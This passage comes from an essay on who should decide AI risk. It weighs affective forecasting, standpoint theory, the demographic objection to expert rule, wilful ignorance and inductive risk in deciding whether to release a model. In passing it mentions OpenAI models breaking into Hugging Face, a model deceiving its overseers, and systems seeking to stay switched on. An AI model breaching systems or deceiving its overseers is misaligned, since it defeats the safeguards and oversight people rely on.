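In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues compared people's predictions of how an event would affect them with reports from others who had been through it. One study, of students at the University of Texas, was about romantic relationships. Another, of current and former assistant professors there, was about tenure, the permanent post that a university grants or refuses after some years. Everyone rated their general happiness from 1 to 7.

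| Event | Average prediction | Average report | People who had been through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breakup, about two months on | 3.89 | 5.42 | 36 |
| A new relationship, about six months on | 5.79 | 5.91 | 57 |
| Refusal of tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 | 7 |
| Refusal of tenure, years six to ten | 4.97 | 5.23 | 13 |
| Tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 | 25 |

Students who had never had a breakup expected one to make them much less happy, but students who had recently had one rated themselves about as happy as those who hadn't. Gilbert and colleagues think people forget that they have a "psychological immune system", the ways they console themselves and explain bad events away. It doesn't work on good events, which may be why single students accurately predicted how happy they would be in a new relationship.

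The comparison has two weaknesses. The people who made the predictions were not the people who reported the results, and some of the students with recent breakups may have ended the relationship themselves and been glad of it. The tenure study avoids the second problem, since hardly anyone wants to be denied tenure, but only seven of its participants had recently been denied it.

Defenders of people's self-knowledge also attribute errors in predicting feelings to the wording of the questions. For *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues asked 439 students before the 2008 US election how they would feel if Barack Obama or John McCain won. Half predicted their general happiness, and half predicted how happy they would be about the result. A few days after the election, the researchers again asked some about their general happiness and others about the result. In this study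 and another about exam grades, people accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the event. They overestimated only its effect on their general happiness, and most had misread that question as asking how they would feel while thinking about the event. A clearer question reduced the error.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* that Levine's team had left out studies that contradicted them and misclassified others. Levine's team answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same after the corrections. Both sides agree that people often exaggerate how much one event will change their lives as a whole, but they disagree about how much of the measured error comes from this.

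People are better at predicting how ordinary events will make them feel. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* describes one study that followed 209 people for a week and another in which 69 people kept diaries for two weeks. Participants could predict which days or events would make them feel better or worse than usual, with small errors about how much. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, which covers real choices such as where to train as a doctor, people predicted the intensity of their feelings better than how long those feelings would last. The medical students who made the most accurate predictions were also more satisfied with their training programmes some months later.

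People who are better at ranking outcomes than at predicting how long they will mind them can still contribute a good deal to a decision about AI risk, though they may ask for too much protection against losses they would get over. An expert who has read the reports of professors who were denied tenure could correct the fears of a professor now facing the decision. But researchers know how those professors felt only because they asked them, so even this expert knowledge came from people who had been through the loss.

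Recovering from a loss also doesn't show that it did no harm. A professor may be cheerful three years after losing his post and still have lost the career he wanted. Levine and colleagues cite research in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their everyday feelings were much the same a few months after the attacks as before, but when asked about the attacks themselves, they said they felt intensely anxious, sad and angry. It would be wrong to conclude from the diaries that the attacks hadn't mattered to them.

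### Optimism and impatience

People also tend to think that bad things are more likely to happen to other people. In a study published in 1980, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought themselves more likely to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones.

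Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that some of this optimism could be a statistical artifact. If a disease strikes one person in ten, the other nine may be right to say that their risk is below average, and a coarse answer scale will hide how far above average the tenth person's risk is. The group then looks too optimistic even if everybody is well informed. Where the optimism is real, people are misjudging the size of a danger, which specialists can often estimate better. An office worker may wrongly believe that AI will replace her colleagues before it replaces her and still know very well what losing her job would do to her family.

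Bias toward the present is more troubling for the argument, because it affects how people act on what matters to them. In a 2006 study, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier examined records from three US health clubs. Members who paid a monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. Each visit cost them over $17, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. They seem to have expected to go more often than they did. With AI, many of the benefits arrive this year and some of the worst dangers would come later, so a public that decided on each model separately might keep choosing the useful product and regret it afterwards.

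Some people know they have this weakness and take precautions. When Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked their savings away, 28% accepted. These customers knew what they wanted and didn't trust themselves to stick to it. A legislature that set its limit on danger in advance would take a similar precaution. Leaving the choice to AI companies wouldn't obviously help, since their managers also face short-term pressure to sell products.

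### A shoe nobody has worn

In all of these studies, people could say afterwards how the outcome had affected them. Nobody can try out an AI catastrophe and then undo it, as a customer can try on a shoe and return it. If the catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would be left to report the harm.

In her book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related problem about ordinary lives, which Mathony and Messerli (2022) set out in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*. People usually make big personal decisions by imagining what each possible future would be like for them and choosing the best. Paul argues that this fails when an experience both teaches people something they could not have learned without having it and changes what they care about most. Her standard case is becoming a parent. People without children can't know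 what being a parent will be like for them, and even if they could, they might value it quite differently once they had a child.

Life after a great change in AI could be transformative in both ways. If machines did nearly all the work and made most of the decisions, someone who now cares a great deal about his job and his vote might find after ten years that he missed neither. It isn't clear whether his present wishes or his later ones should count. People may also fail to expect such a change in their wishes, because they tend to exaggerate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones (Happier Lives Institute, *Affective forecasting*, 2025). Paul's argument is as much a problem for people who are sure they would love such a world as for those who dread it.

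Mathony and Messerli tested Paul's claim against the research on forecasting. They started from 84 studies that Levine and colleagues had collected, and dropped those that weren't about general happiness or whose events couldn't be classed as transformative or non-transformative. This left four studies of transformative events, with 926 people, and 44 studies of other events, with 4,104. The average forecasting error was about 0.71 standard deviations for transformative events and 0.70 for the others. They conclude that being transformative doesn't make an experience harder to imagine.

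Four studies can't support such a general conclusion. The statistical test also seems to treat each participant as independent evidence, although the participants come from only a few studies of a few events. This makes the result look more certain than it is. Mathony and Messerli concede that they can't show that participants made their predictions by imagining themselves in the situation, as Paul's argument requires. A happiness rating also doesn't measure whether a person's deepest preferences have changed. Even if the result is right, it offers little reassurance, because people's predictions were off by a fair amount for both kinds of event.

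An AI catastrophe is also harder to picture than anything in those studies. Gilbert and colleagues note that even "going blind" can mean losing one's sight slowly to an inherited disease or suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire. People who imagine one may react differently to the other. "Losing control of AI" could mean anything from a long series of power cuts to everyone's death.

Paul suggests that people facing a transformative choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, instead of trying to predict how much they will enjoy it. That may be good advice for a couple deciding whether to have children, but an AI company that used it to decide whether to build superhuman machines would be choosing for everyone else too.

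One reply to the objection is that no expert has lived through an AI catastrophe either, so experts can't claim to know from experience what it would be like. This is true, but premise 2 says that affected people know something experts don't, and equal ignorance doesn't give them that advantage. Experts also have some experience of smaller failures. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, people who understood the systems could learn how safeguards fail, which helps in estimating how likely a worse failure is.

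A better reply is that people can know what they would lose without having lost it. A mother doesn't have to lose her children to know what they mean to her. This knowledge concerns what she values now, so errors in predicting her later feelings undermine it much less. In Gilbert's studies people went wrong largely because they forgot that they would recover, and nobody recovers from extinction. Paul's problem also mostly disappears in the case of extinction, because there would be no later self with different preferences. The problem remains for any catastrophe that people survive, including one in which they gradually get used to having no control over their lives.

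The reply shows that ordinary people know what extinction would take from them. But AI researchers know this about themselves too, which is a problem for premise 2. They have children and plans of their own, and an engineer has as much to lose by dying as a nurse. Extinction would also destroy things that go beyond the interests of anyone now living, such as the lives of people not yet born, and knowing one's own life well doesn't settle how much weight to give them.

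The main thing people know that experts don't is how the danger compares with the other things at stake in their lives. A woman with untreatable cancer might lose two years of life if everyone died, and thirty if safety work delayed the drug that would have cured her. A healthy man with small children might lose almost nothing from a delay of a few months. Both know that extinction would be terrible, but they could reasonably disagree about how long to wait.

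## Social position and what experts fail to see

The woman with cancer and the healthy father would weigh a delay differently because their circumstances differ. AI researchers' circumstances differ too, so a defender of expert rule could say that the profession already contains enough ordinary experience to decide well for everyone. This is plausible only if researchers' lives are enough like other people's. Since the 1970s and 1980s, feminist philosophers and sociologists have argued for standpoint theory, the view that people in comfortable positions tend to miss the same kinds of things. A standpoint is a critical understanding of society that people can reach from a disadvantaged position and that better-placed people tend to miss.

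### Three claims about knowledge and position

Standpoint theorists make three claims that are easy to confuse. One is that what people know depends partly on their place in society. In 1986 the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gave a well-known example, Black American women who cooked and cleaned for white families. They saw their employers' private lives every day but knew they would never belong to the family, so Collins called them "outsiders within". They could notice things that the families took for granted and that most Black people never saw. If Collins is right, AI specialists' knowledge also has gaps that come from where they live and work. Everyone else's knowledge has such gaps too, so this claim alone gives no reason to prefer anyone else's judgment to theirs.

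Another claim is that people have to achieve a standpoint. The political theorist Nancy Hartsock argued this in 1983, adapting Marx's idea that factory workers could come to understand capitalism better than factory owners. She thought that powerful people organise society so that their own view of it looks natural to everybody, and that those they dominate must work out a better view through study and political struggle. In 1975, for example, a group of women in Ithaca, New York, met to discuss the case of Carmita Wood, who had left her job at Cornell University because of a professor's advances. Each woman had known that she was miserable at work, but at the meeting they found that they had been through similar things, and they named their shared problem sexual harassment.

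The graduate with eighty unanswered applications might similarly benefit from comparing her results with other graduates'. They might find that the same few employers had stopped replying to everyone, though not why.

If standpoints take work to reach, an expert who interviews affected people one at a time may hear only the explanations those people have picked up from employers or the news. But outsiders can do some of that work too, which helps the defender of expert rule. The philosopher Sandra Harding wanted researchers of every background to start their questions from the lives of marginalised people, because scientists who share an assumption won't find it by checking each other's results. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025), which applies standpoint theory to AI, also allows that people outside a group can reach its standpoint, as long as the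 standpoint stays connected to the group's social situation.

The boldest claim is that social disadvantage can give people an advantage in knowledge. Domestic workers, for example, have to understand their employers to keep their jobs, while employers don't need to understand their workers. The philosopher Alison Wylie argued in 2003 that such an advantage is never automatic and depends on what someone is trying to find out. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* likewise limits the advantage to certain subjects. In one of its examples, a Black woman in the US who has reached the relevant standpoint recognises some patterns of behaviour better than people who haven't.

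This claim threatens expert rule because it means that some non-specialists know more than specialists about certain subjects. However, those subjects mostly concern how people with power treat people without it, and people don't learn from being poor whether a model can help make a virus.

### Who the AI risk experts are

How much specialists miss depends on who they are. The most detailed recent evidence comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, who questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 269 experts whose gender is known, 184 (68%) were men, 71 were women and 14 gave another answer. The region is known for 211:

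| Region | Share of the 211 (rounded) | Number of experts |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 43% | 91 |
| Europe | 36% | 76 |
| Asia | 8% | 17 |
| Oceania | 7% | 15 |
| Middle East | 3% | 6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1% | 3 |
| Africa | 1% | 2 |
| Elsewhere | under 1% | 1 |

The experts were volunteers. Saeri and colleagues found them through conference lists, publications, referrals and an open form, and acknowledge that the panel isn't perfectly representative. They add that some surveys in AI have had 90% male respondents. Their breakdown leaves out income, class and ethnicity, which matter at least as much to standpoint theorists as gender and region do. Only nine of the 227 experts whose type of employer is known worked at a company building the most advanced models, so the figures are weak evidence about the people who decide on releases.

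Participants needed two years in a relevant professional role or three substantial research contributions. Someone who had spent five years labelling violent text for an AI company would probably not have qualified.

Even so, these experts did recognize harms to other people. They judged AI users and affected people the most vulnerable groups, usually rating their vulnerability 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. They also estimated an 18% chance that AI would cause a catastrophic concentration of power within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion or comparable damage to institutions.

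Well-placed people can therefore see such dangers to some extent, contrary to a crude version of standpoint theory. But the survey treated affected people as a single category, so a rating of 5 doesn't distinguish a data worker in Nairobi from a borrower in Toronto or show what would hurt either of them.

### The demographic objection

In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), David Estlund turns worries about who the experts are into an argument about political power. He grants that a better-educated population will tend to govern itself more wisely, other things being equal, but denies that this justifies Mill's proposal to give better-educated people extra votes. Educated people may also be more likely to have some trait that makes them govern worse, and that trait could cancel out the benefit of their education. Estlund calls this the demographic objection. In his simplest example, the people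 who seek education happen to be more racist than others, and remain so after they graduate.

Officials could correct the sample by giving the extra votes to a subset of educated people whose mix of race, class and gender matches the country's. Estlund replies that a critic could then ask whether the subset also matches the country in religion. If officials corrected for that too, the critic could ask about traits they can't measure, such as hidden racism, or traits nobody has thought of.

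Estlund claims only that people can reasonably suspect that such traits exist. That is enough for his argument because he holds that rulers must be able to justify their power in terms that nobody could reasonably reject. Readers who don't accept that demanding principle will want evidence that a trait is real before they treat it as an objection to expert rule.

Jason Brennan replied in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018), where he argues that concern for fairness doesn't lead to equal votes and that predictions of harm to disadvantaged people rely on questionable assumptions. In a later summary, *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), he points out that real electorates are also skewed, because richer, employed and middle-aged people vote more, even where voting is compulsory. He then ranks eight systems by how much extra power they give to advantaged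 people. His own adjusted vote gives them the least, followed by the lottery with training, and both rank ahead of universal suffrage.

This ranking is awkward for anyone who wants specialists to run AI policy. Brennan places values-only voting, in which citizens choose the aims and experts choose the means, below universal suffrage, followed by a veto for experts. Extra votes for knowledgeable people and restricted suffrage come last. Leaving release decisions to specialists is much more like an expert veto than like a lottery or an adjusted vote in which everybody takes part, so by Brennan's own ranking the demographic objection has some force against it.

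In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021), Ingham and Wiens argue that the case for expert rule rests on a statistical mistake. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because people at high risk are more likely to take them. Similarly, political knowledge may improve everybody's judgment, yet the people who acquire it may still judge worse on average if whatever led them to acquire it also distorts their judgment. Partisans, for instance, may study politics to win arguments. Brennan's adjusted vote doesn't solve this problem, since statisticians can correct only for traits they have measured. Ingham and Wiens conclude that nobody has given a good reason to expect knowledgeable people to vote better, not that they would vote worse.

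People who study AI risk are self-selected too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as money or staying switched on. It also found that 58% were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people can't check unaided.

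The experts' familiarity with such concepts correlated with their views of the risk, and the paper suggests that sceptics may mostly be people who don't know the field. But people who already feared AI had more reason to read about it, so the same correlation could appear even if the reading changed nobody's mind. A panel of AI safety specialists might be unusually cautious, and a panel of product engineers unusually bold, for reasons that have little to do with what either group knows.

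Ingham and Wiens don't think their argument undermines all expertise. Engineers should be the ones to choose between two bridge designs, because their class or gender may have no effect on which design they pick, and officials can exclude anyone with a financial interest. Testing whether a model would help a novice make a virus is similar. Setting the danger threshold is different, because a person's income, health and hopes for the technology could plausibly affect their answer.

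The demographic objection also supports public control less than its defenders might hope. Estlund admits that the same doubts apply to any group with supposed special insight. He mentions victims of injustice, whose experience may have taught them what injustice is but also damaged them in other ways. This counts against giving them extra power on the basis of standpoint theory. Ingham and Wiens likewise say that their argument is no reason to endorse universal suffrage. In a democracy, such doubts leave the voting rules unchanged. But companies already make most decisions about AI risk, so anyone who wants to move that power to the public needs a positive reason to expect better decisions.

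### Not wanting to know

In *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy*, Bhatia argues that privileged people have a motive to stay ignorant of how others live. They want to think of themselves as good, which is harder if they look closely at whom their advantages harm. He imagines a white mother, Catherine, who chooses a suburb with an almost entirely white school because she wants her child to have better prospects. She isn't hostile to anyone and may well prefer mixed schools. But if she thought hard about what such schools do to other people's children, she would have to give up the school or stop thinking of herself as fair, so she avoids the subject.

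Bhatia argues that an exam wouldn't detect this avoidance, because people can know the facts and still avoid thinking about them. Catherine could pass a test on segregation and still not dwell on it when she makes her own choices. Similarly, an AI executive could give a well-informed talk on data workers' conditions and never think about them when setting a release date.

Bhatia's main evidence is an experiment that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published in 2007. One person chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5, and the choice also determined how much a stranger received. In one version, the chooser could see that the stranger would get $1 under A and $5 under B. Only about a quarter of people in that version chose A, the selfish option, according to Big Think.

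In another version, the researchers hid the stranger's payments, which were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both people. The chooser could click a button to see the payments for free. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% chose without looking.

Later studies have mostly confirmed this. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, found the same in a double-blind experiment. Across 14 published studies with 3,332 participants, Grossman and Hua count 1,492 people, or 45%, who stayed ignorant. The rate ranged from 16% to 73%, however, and they also mention studies that found no effect, one of them in Norway. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. It found that 40% of people avoided information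 they could easily have had, and that this lowered altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points.

Bhatia's argument requires that people look away to protect their self-image, which is less clear. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, added a control group whose choices affected two strangers and not themselves. These participants had no selfish choice to excuse, yet many still avoided the information. Across four studies with 4,626 participants, Exley and Kessler estimate that concern about image explains at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance. The rest may come from laziness, inattention, confusion or a dislike of choosing between people.

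This weakens the idea that privilege plays a special part in overlooking people, but it doesn't answer the objection to expert rule, because experts who overlook people through inattention still overlook them. These experiments also didn't compare rich people with poor people. They put participants in a position to gain at a stranger's expense, and many preferred not to find out how the stranger would be affected. Ordinary customers who benefit from a cheap AI assistant also have a reason not to ask who labelled its training data.

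Small changes in procedure can also greatly reduce avoidance. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014), Grossman found that 45% of participants stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payments, 25% when they had to click either way, and only 3% when they had to click to avoid learning. Serra Garcia and Szech (2019) found that a small payment could cut ignorance by more than half. A company might therefore reduce avoidance somewhat by putting a report on affected people in front of its executives before each release.

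Bhatia expects avoidance to be stronger outside the laboratory, where people can't learn about others' lives with one click. The facts there are scattered, and people interpret them through ideas that already suit them. This conjecture is reasonable, but he says it needs more research.

### What sheep farmers and AIDS patients knew

Experts can also miss things they have good reason to want to know. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in northwest England. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there, at first for three weeks. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. The scientists had assumed the caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, which bind it. In the acid peat of the hills, plants can still absorb it, and sheep then eat the plants.

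The British sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers. They hadn't known how caesium behaves in peat either, but they knew about sheep. Scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition in pens, which would spoil the experiment. According to Wynne, the scientists ignored them and later abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to hold back their lambs until the radiation fell, but the farmers knew this would use up grass their flocks needed later.

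The American sociologist Steven Epstein describes a similar case in *Impure Science* (1996). In the late 1980s, people with AIDS and their allies taught themselves enough immunology and statistics to argue with the scientists who ran drug trials. For a clean comparison, the scientists wanted some patients on a placebo and nobody taking other medicines. The activists knew that patients who were afraid of dying on a placebo took their capsules to chemists for analysis, shared drugs with other participants and secretly used other treatments. Rigorously designed trials could therefore produce muddled data. Researchers came to accept much of this, loosened the rules of some trials and gave activists seats on the committees that planned them.

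The farmers knew how the experts' plans would work on actual hills, and the patients knew how they would work with frightened people. This practical knowledge of local conditions would have improved the science even if nobody had cared what the farmers or patients wanted. It is less clear that the knowledge came from disadvantage. The farmers understood grazing because they farmed, and many of the leading AIDS activists were well-educated white men, though illness and prejudice had given them an urgent reason to look closely. The two cases support consulting people with relevant experience more clearly than they support standpoint theory.

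These cases are also famous partly because the lay people turned out to be right. Many parents of autistic children were convinced, from watching their own children, that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had caused the condition, but large studies found no link. The parents knew when the symptoms had appeared, but they couldn't observe the cause.

### From harms already felt to catastrophes

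Some harms from automated systems closely resemble the farmers' case. From 2015 the Australian government ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly claimed too much welfare. A computer divided a person's yearly income evenly across the year's fortnights, and the government demanded money back when the result didn't match what the person had reported. Anyone who worked irregular shifts could see why this was wrong. The government eventually conceded that debts based on this method were unlawful.

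Data workers have knowledge of this kind as well. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had been paid less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help make ChatGPT safer. They know how the work affects their sleep and whether the counselling they are offered helps. An engineer in California could learn this by asking them, but not from the labels.

*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) argues that affected communities have evidence of such harms that audits and simulations can't capture. It proposes giving these communities more power as the risk rises, from consultation on low-risk systems to a possible veto over high-risk ones. There may be good reasons to do this, but the communities' experience isn't one of them if the risk is a catastrophe that has never happened. Experience with a faulty benefits system, for example, wouldn't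 help someone estimate how likely a future model is to deceive the people overseeing it.

Some practical knowledge still carries over, because plans for preventing a catastrophe depend on what people do. A company may assume that suppliers will check who is ordering dangerous DNA, or that an operator on a night shift will notice an alarm and shut a system down. People who do those jobs know whether anyone follows the procedure when they are busy, much as AIDS patients knew whether anyone followed the rules of a trial. An emergency plan may assume that every family has a car and a week's food, and poorer families would notice the mistake first. Such knowledge could change estimates of how well safeguards will work, or how many people would die if they failed, even though it reveals almost nothing about the model.

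### Who would speak for affected people

Affected people who know something important may still disagree about what to do. Of two data workers who know the job, one might want strict limits on how much violent text anyone has to read, while the other fears that the company would then move the work to another country. A standpoint theorist can reply that a standpoint is an understanding people work towards together, so disagreement along the way is normal. That is fair, but someone who has to make a decision this month still needs to know whose view to follow.

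Dewey's complaint that experts lose touch seems to apply to spokespeople as well, including the AIDS activists. By the early 1990s the activists disagreed about whether to keep pressing for faster access to drugs or to insist on better evidence that the drugs worked. Some of those who had learned the most science left the protest group ACT UP in 1992 and formed their own organisation. Women and people of colour complained that the white men on the committees neglected their needs. Sahoo and Chhawacharia concede that it is unclear how to identify community representatives and establish that they are legitimate.

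These difficulties are a stronger objection to giving a group a single veto than to listening to its members. If data workers disagree about a limit, a decision-maker who hears both sides at least learns that it would help some of them and put others out of work. People with no voice pose a harder problem, since nobody can ask them whether a spokesperson's account is accurate.

A defender of expert rule could accept most of this and recruit a more varied body of experts. That would be easier than sharing power, and it would probably help. Collins's outsiders within saw much because they knew two social worlds, and an AI researcher who once labelled data for a living might be in a similar position. One official who had recently worked irregular shifts might have spotted the flaw in Robodebt before any letters went out.

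But recruits from different backgrounds still pass through the same universities and companies, and those who stay may already think like their colleagues. Their knowledge also goes out of date. An engineer who left Lagos for San Francisco twenty years ago knows what it was like to be poor in Lagos then. If the 211 experts whose region is known had matched the world's population, about 40 of them would have come from Africa instead of two. But all 211 would still have had professional careers in AI or its risks, and few would have labelled violent text for a living or lost a welfare payment because of a computer error.

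## Where value judgments enter technical assessments of AI risk

A defender of expert rule could grant that hardly any AI specialists have lost a welfare payment to a computer error, but reply that they don't need that experience to measure whether a model can help make a virus. If decisions about AI risk consisted mostly of such measurements, premise 1 would matter little, and specialists could decide nearly everything alone. The amount of power that expertise can justify therefore depends on how much of a decision these measurements settle.

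### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, compares the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poisonous ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Testing a sample can't prove either claim, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. Rudner argues that we need much stronger evidence about the drug because a mistake could kill people. This higher standard comes from a moral judgment about the two mistakes, not from the samples.

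Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses, which is part of science itself. He thought earlier arguments, that scientists choose which problems to study and bring their prejudices to work, were too weak. Critics could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and that a good scientist keeps prejudice out of it. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves the question.

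The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this problem inductive risk. It is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence, when the two errors would cause different harms.

A simple AI case makes the problem precise. Suppose a company can only release a model or withhold it, and the model is either dangerous or safe. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous, B the loss from withholding a safe model (cures that arrive late, for example) and L the loss from releasing a dangerous one. An expected loss is a loss multiplied by its probability. Withholding the model has an expected loss of (1 − p) × B, because the company gives up B only if the model was safe. Releasing it has an expected loss of p × L. Withholding is better when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × B, which gives the following rule:

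Withhold the model if p > B / (B + L).

Suppose two evaluators agree that p is 5%, but one thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 9 times as bad as withholding a safe one, and the other thinks it would be 99 times as bad. The table sets B at 1.

| | L | Threshold | Expected loss from release | Expected loss from withholding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 9 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.95 | Release |
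| Second evaluator | 99 | 1% | 4.95 | 0.95 | Withhold |

Neither evaluator has misread a test. More testing would end their disagreement if it moved p below 1% or above 10%, but not if p stayed in between.

The rule puts deaths, cures and profits on a single scale and ignores who bears each loss. It also considers only two options, while real companies have more. Someone who thinks it wrong to gamble with other people's lives might refuse to decide by expected losses at all. But that person still needs a way to decide which error is worse, and no test of the model will provide one.

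### Reporting a number and leaving the rest to others

Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let the people who use the result decide what to do. On this view, the two evaluators should both report 5% and leave the threshold to a minister or a parliament. Betz argues similarly in *In defence of the value free ideal* that scientists can avoid value judgments by stating their uncertainties openly and wording their findings carefully, as the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, does.

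Rudner anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, so the same problem comes back. This isn't very convincing, since an evaluator could instead report a range and describe how much evidence supports it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but that his conclusion survives because in practice advisers have to communicate their results to policymakers in a particular form. An evaluator who thinks the danger lies somewhere between 3% and 8% may have to choose between "unlikely" and "a serious possibility". *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* points out that the climate panel has to translate claims too. Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, also doubt that careful wording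 can make science value-free, though they think there may be good political reasons for wording claims carefully.

A better reply to Jeffrey concerns the choices scientists make before they have any number to report. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), illustrates them with research on dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats dioxin for two years and then looked for tumours. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree and settled the matter by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules.

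A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, and one who calls them all malignant will do the opposite. The usual safeguard is to hide from the pathologist which animals received the poison, but this didn't fully work here because high doses cause liver damage the pathologist can see.

Scientists still had to interpret the pathologists' counts, and Douglas argues that this involved another choice between errors. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer, but a group of 50 rats can't reveal an effect that occurs in one animal in a hundred. Larger groups would have helped, but even a study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. Scientists therefore had to assume either that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose or that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. Countries that made the first assumption allowed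 about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that made the second, such as the US.

Tests of AI models require similar choices. Suppose evaluators ask fifty student volunteers to spend a weekend trying to grow a harmless virus, half of them with a model's help and half with only a search engine. The evaluators have to decide whether a volunteer who completes most of the steps has succeeded, and how large a difference between the groups could be due to chance. They also have to decide what the results imply about a terrorist who has a year to work. If parliament has set a risk limit of 1%, and defensible choices produce estimates from 0.3% to 3%, the evaluators will in effect decide whether the company can release the model.

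Douglas argues that values help determine how much evidence scientists should demand, but that wanting something to be true is no evidence that it is. Her argument therefore doesn't justify a company reading an ambiguous test generously because it wants to launch a product. She also accepts that when a scientist is almost certain, the consequences of being wrong hardly matter.

Scientists are rarely almost certain about AI catastrophes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that an expert's calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose physicists calculate that a new particle collider has one chance in a billion of causing a disaster, but there is one chance in a thousand that their argument contains a mistake. If the argument is mistaken, the chance of disaster might be one in ten thousand. The overall probability is then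 about one in ten million, a hundred times the physicists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Somebody has to judge how likely such a mistake is, usually without data.

In practice, the experts may also choose the threshold. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that the level of catastrophe risk considered acceptable depended on the personal criteria of whichever scientists a research facility consulted. Those criteria may not match the views of the public or even of risk specialists.

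### Five questions about one release

A decision about a single model raises different kinds of questions. The table lists five that would arise for the drug model that could also help someone make a virus, starting with the most factual.

| Question | Evidence that would help | Value judgment that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Does this model help a novice build a weapon? | Trials with and without the model | How to treat borderline results |
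| How likely is anyone to use it that way? | Past attacks, police intelligence, forecasts | How seriously to take thin evidence of a terrible outcome |
| Are its safeguards good enough for release? | Attempts to break them | How often they may fail |
| Which harms count as catastrophic? | How many people each harm would affect, and for how long | Whether losing freedom can be as bad as losing lives |
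| Is delay worth the cures it postpones? | Which cures would come later, and by how much | How to weigh patients' lives against a danger to everyone |

Even the last question is partly factual, because cures have to be weighed only if a delay would postpone them. A company that announces a model is safe to release has implicitly answered all five questions, although its tests may have addressed only the first and third.

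The fourth question concerns definitions, which can have large effects. In *The WHO and the ‘Whose Values?’ Problem*, Cairns describes how the World Health Organization (WHO) changed its account of a pandemic in 2009. Its 2003 guidelines had said that a pandemic causes "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". The WHO dropped that part in May 2009, while a new swine flu was spreading, and in June it declared a pandemic, a strong signal to governments to activate their emergency plans. The flu turned out to be mild for most people, and the Council of Europe accused the WHO of redefining the word. The WHO answered that it had changed a description, not a definition. Its director-general decided whether to declare a pandemic, advised by a committee of 15 experts who met in private.

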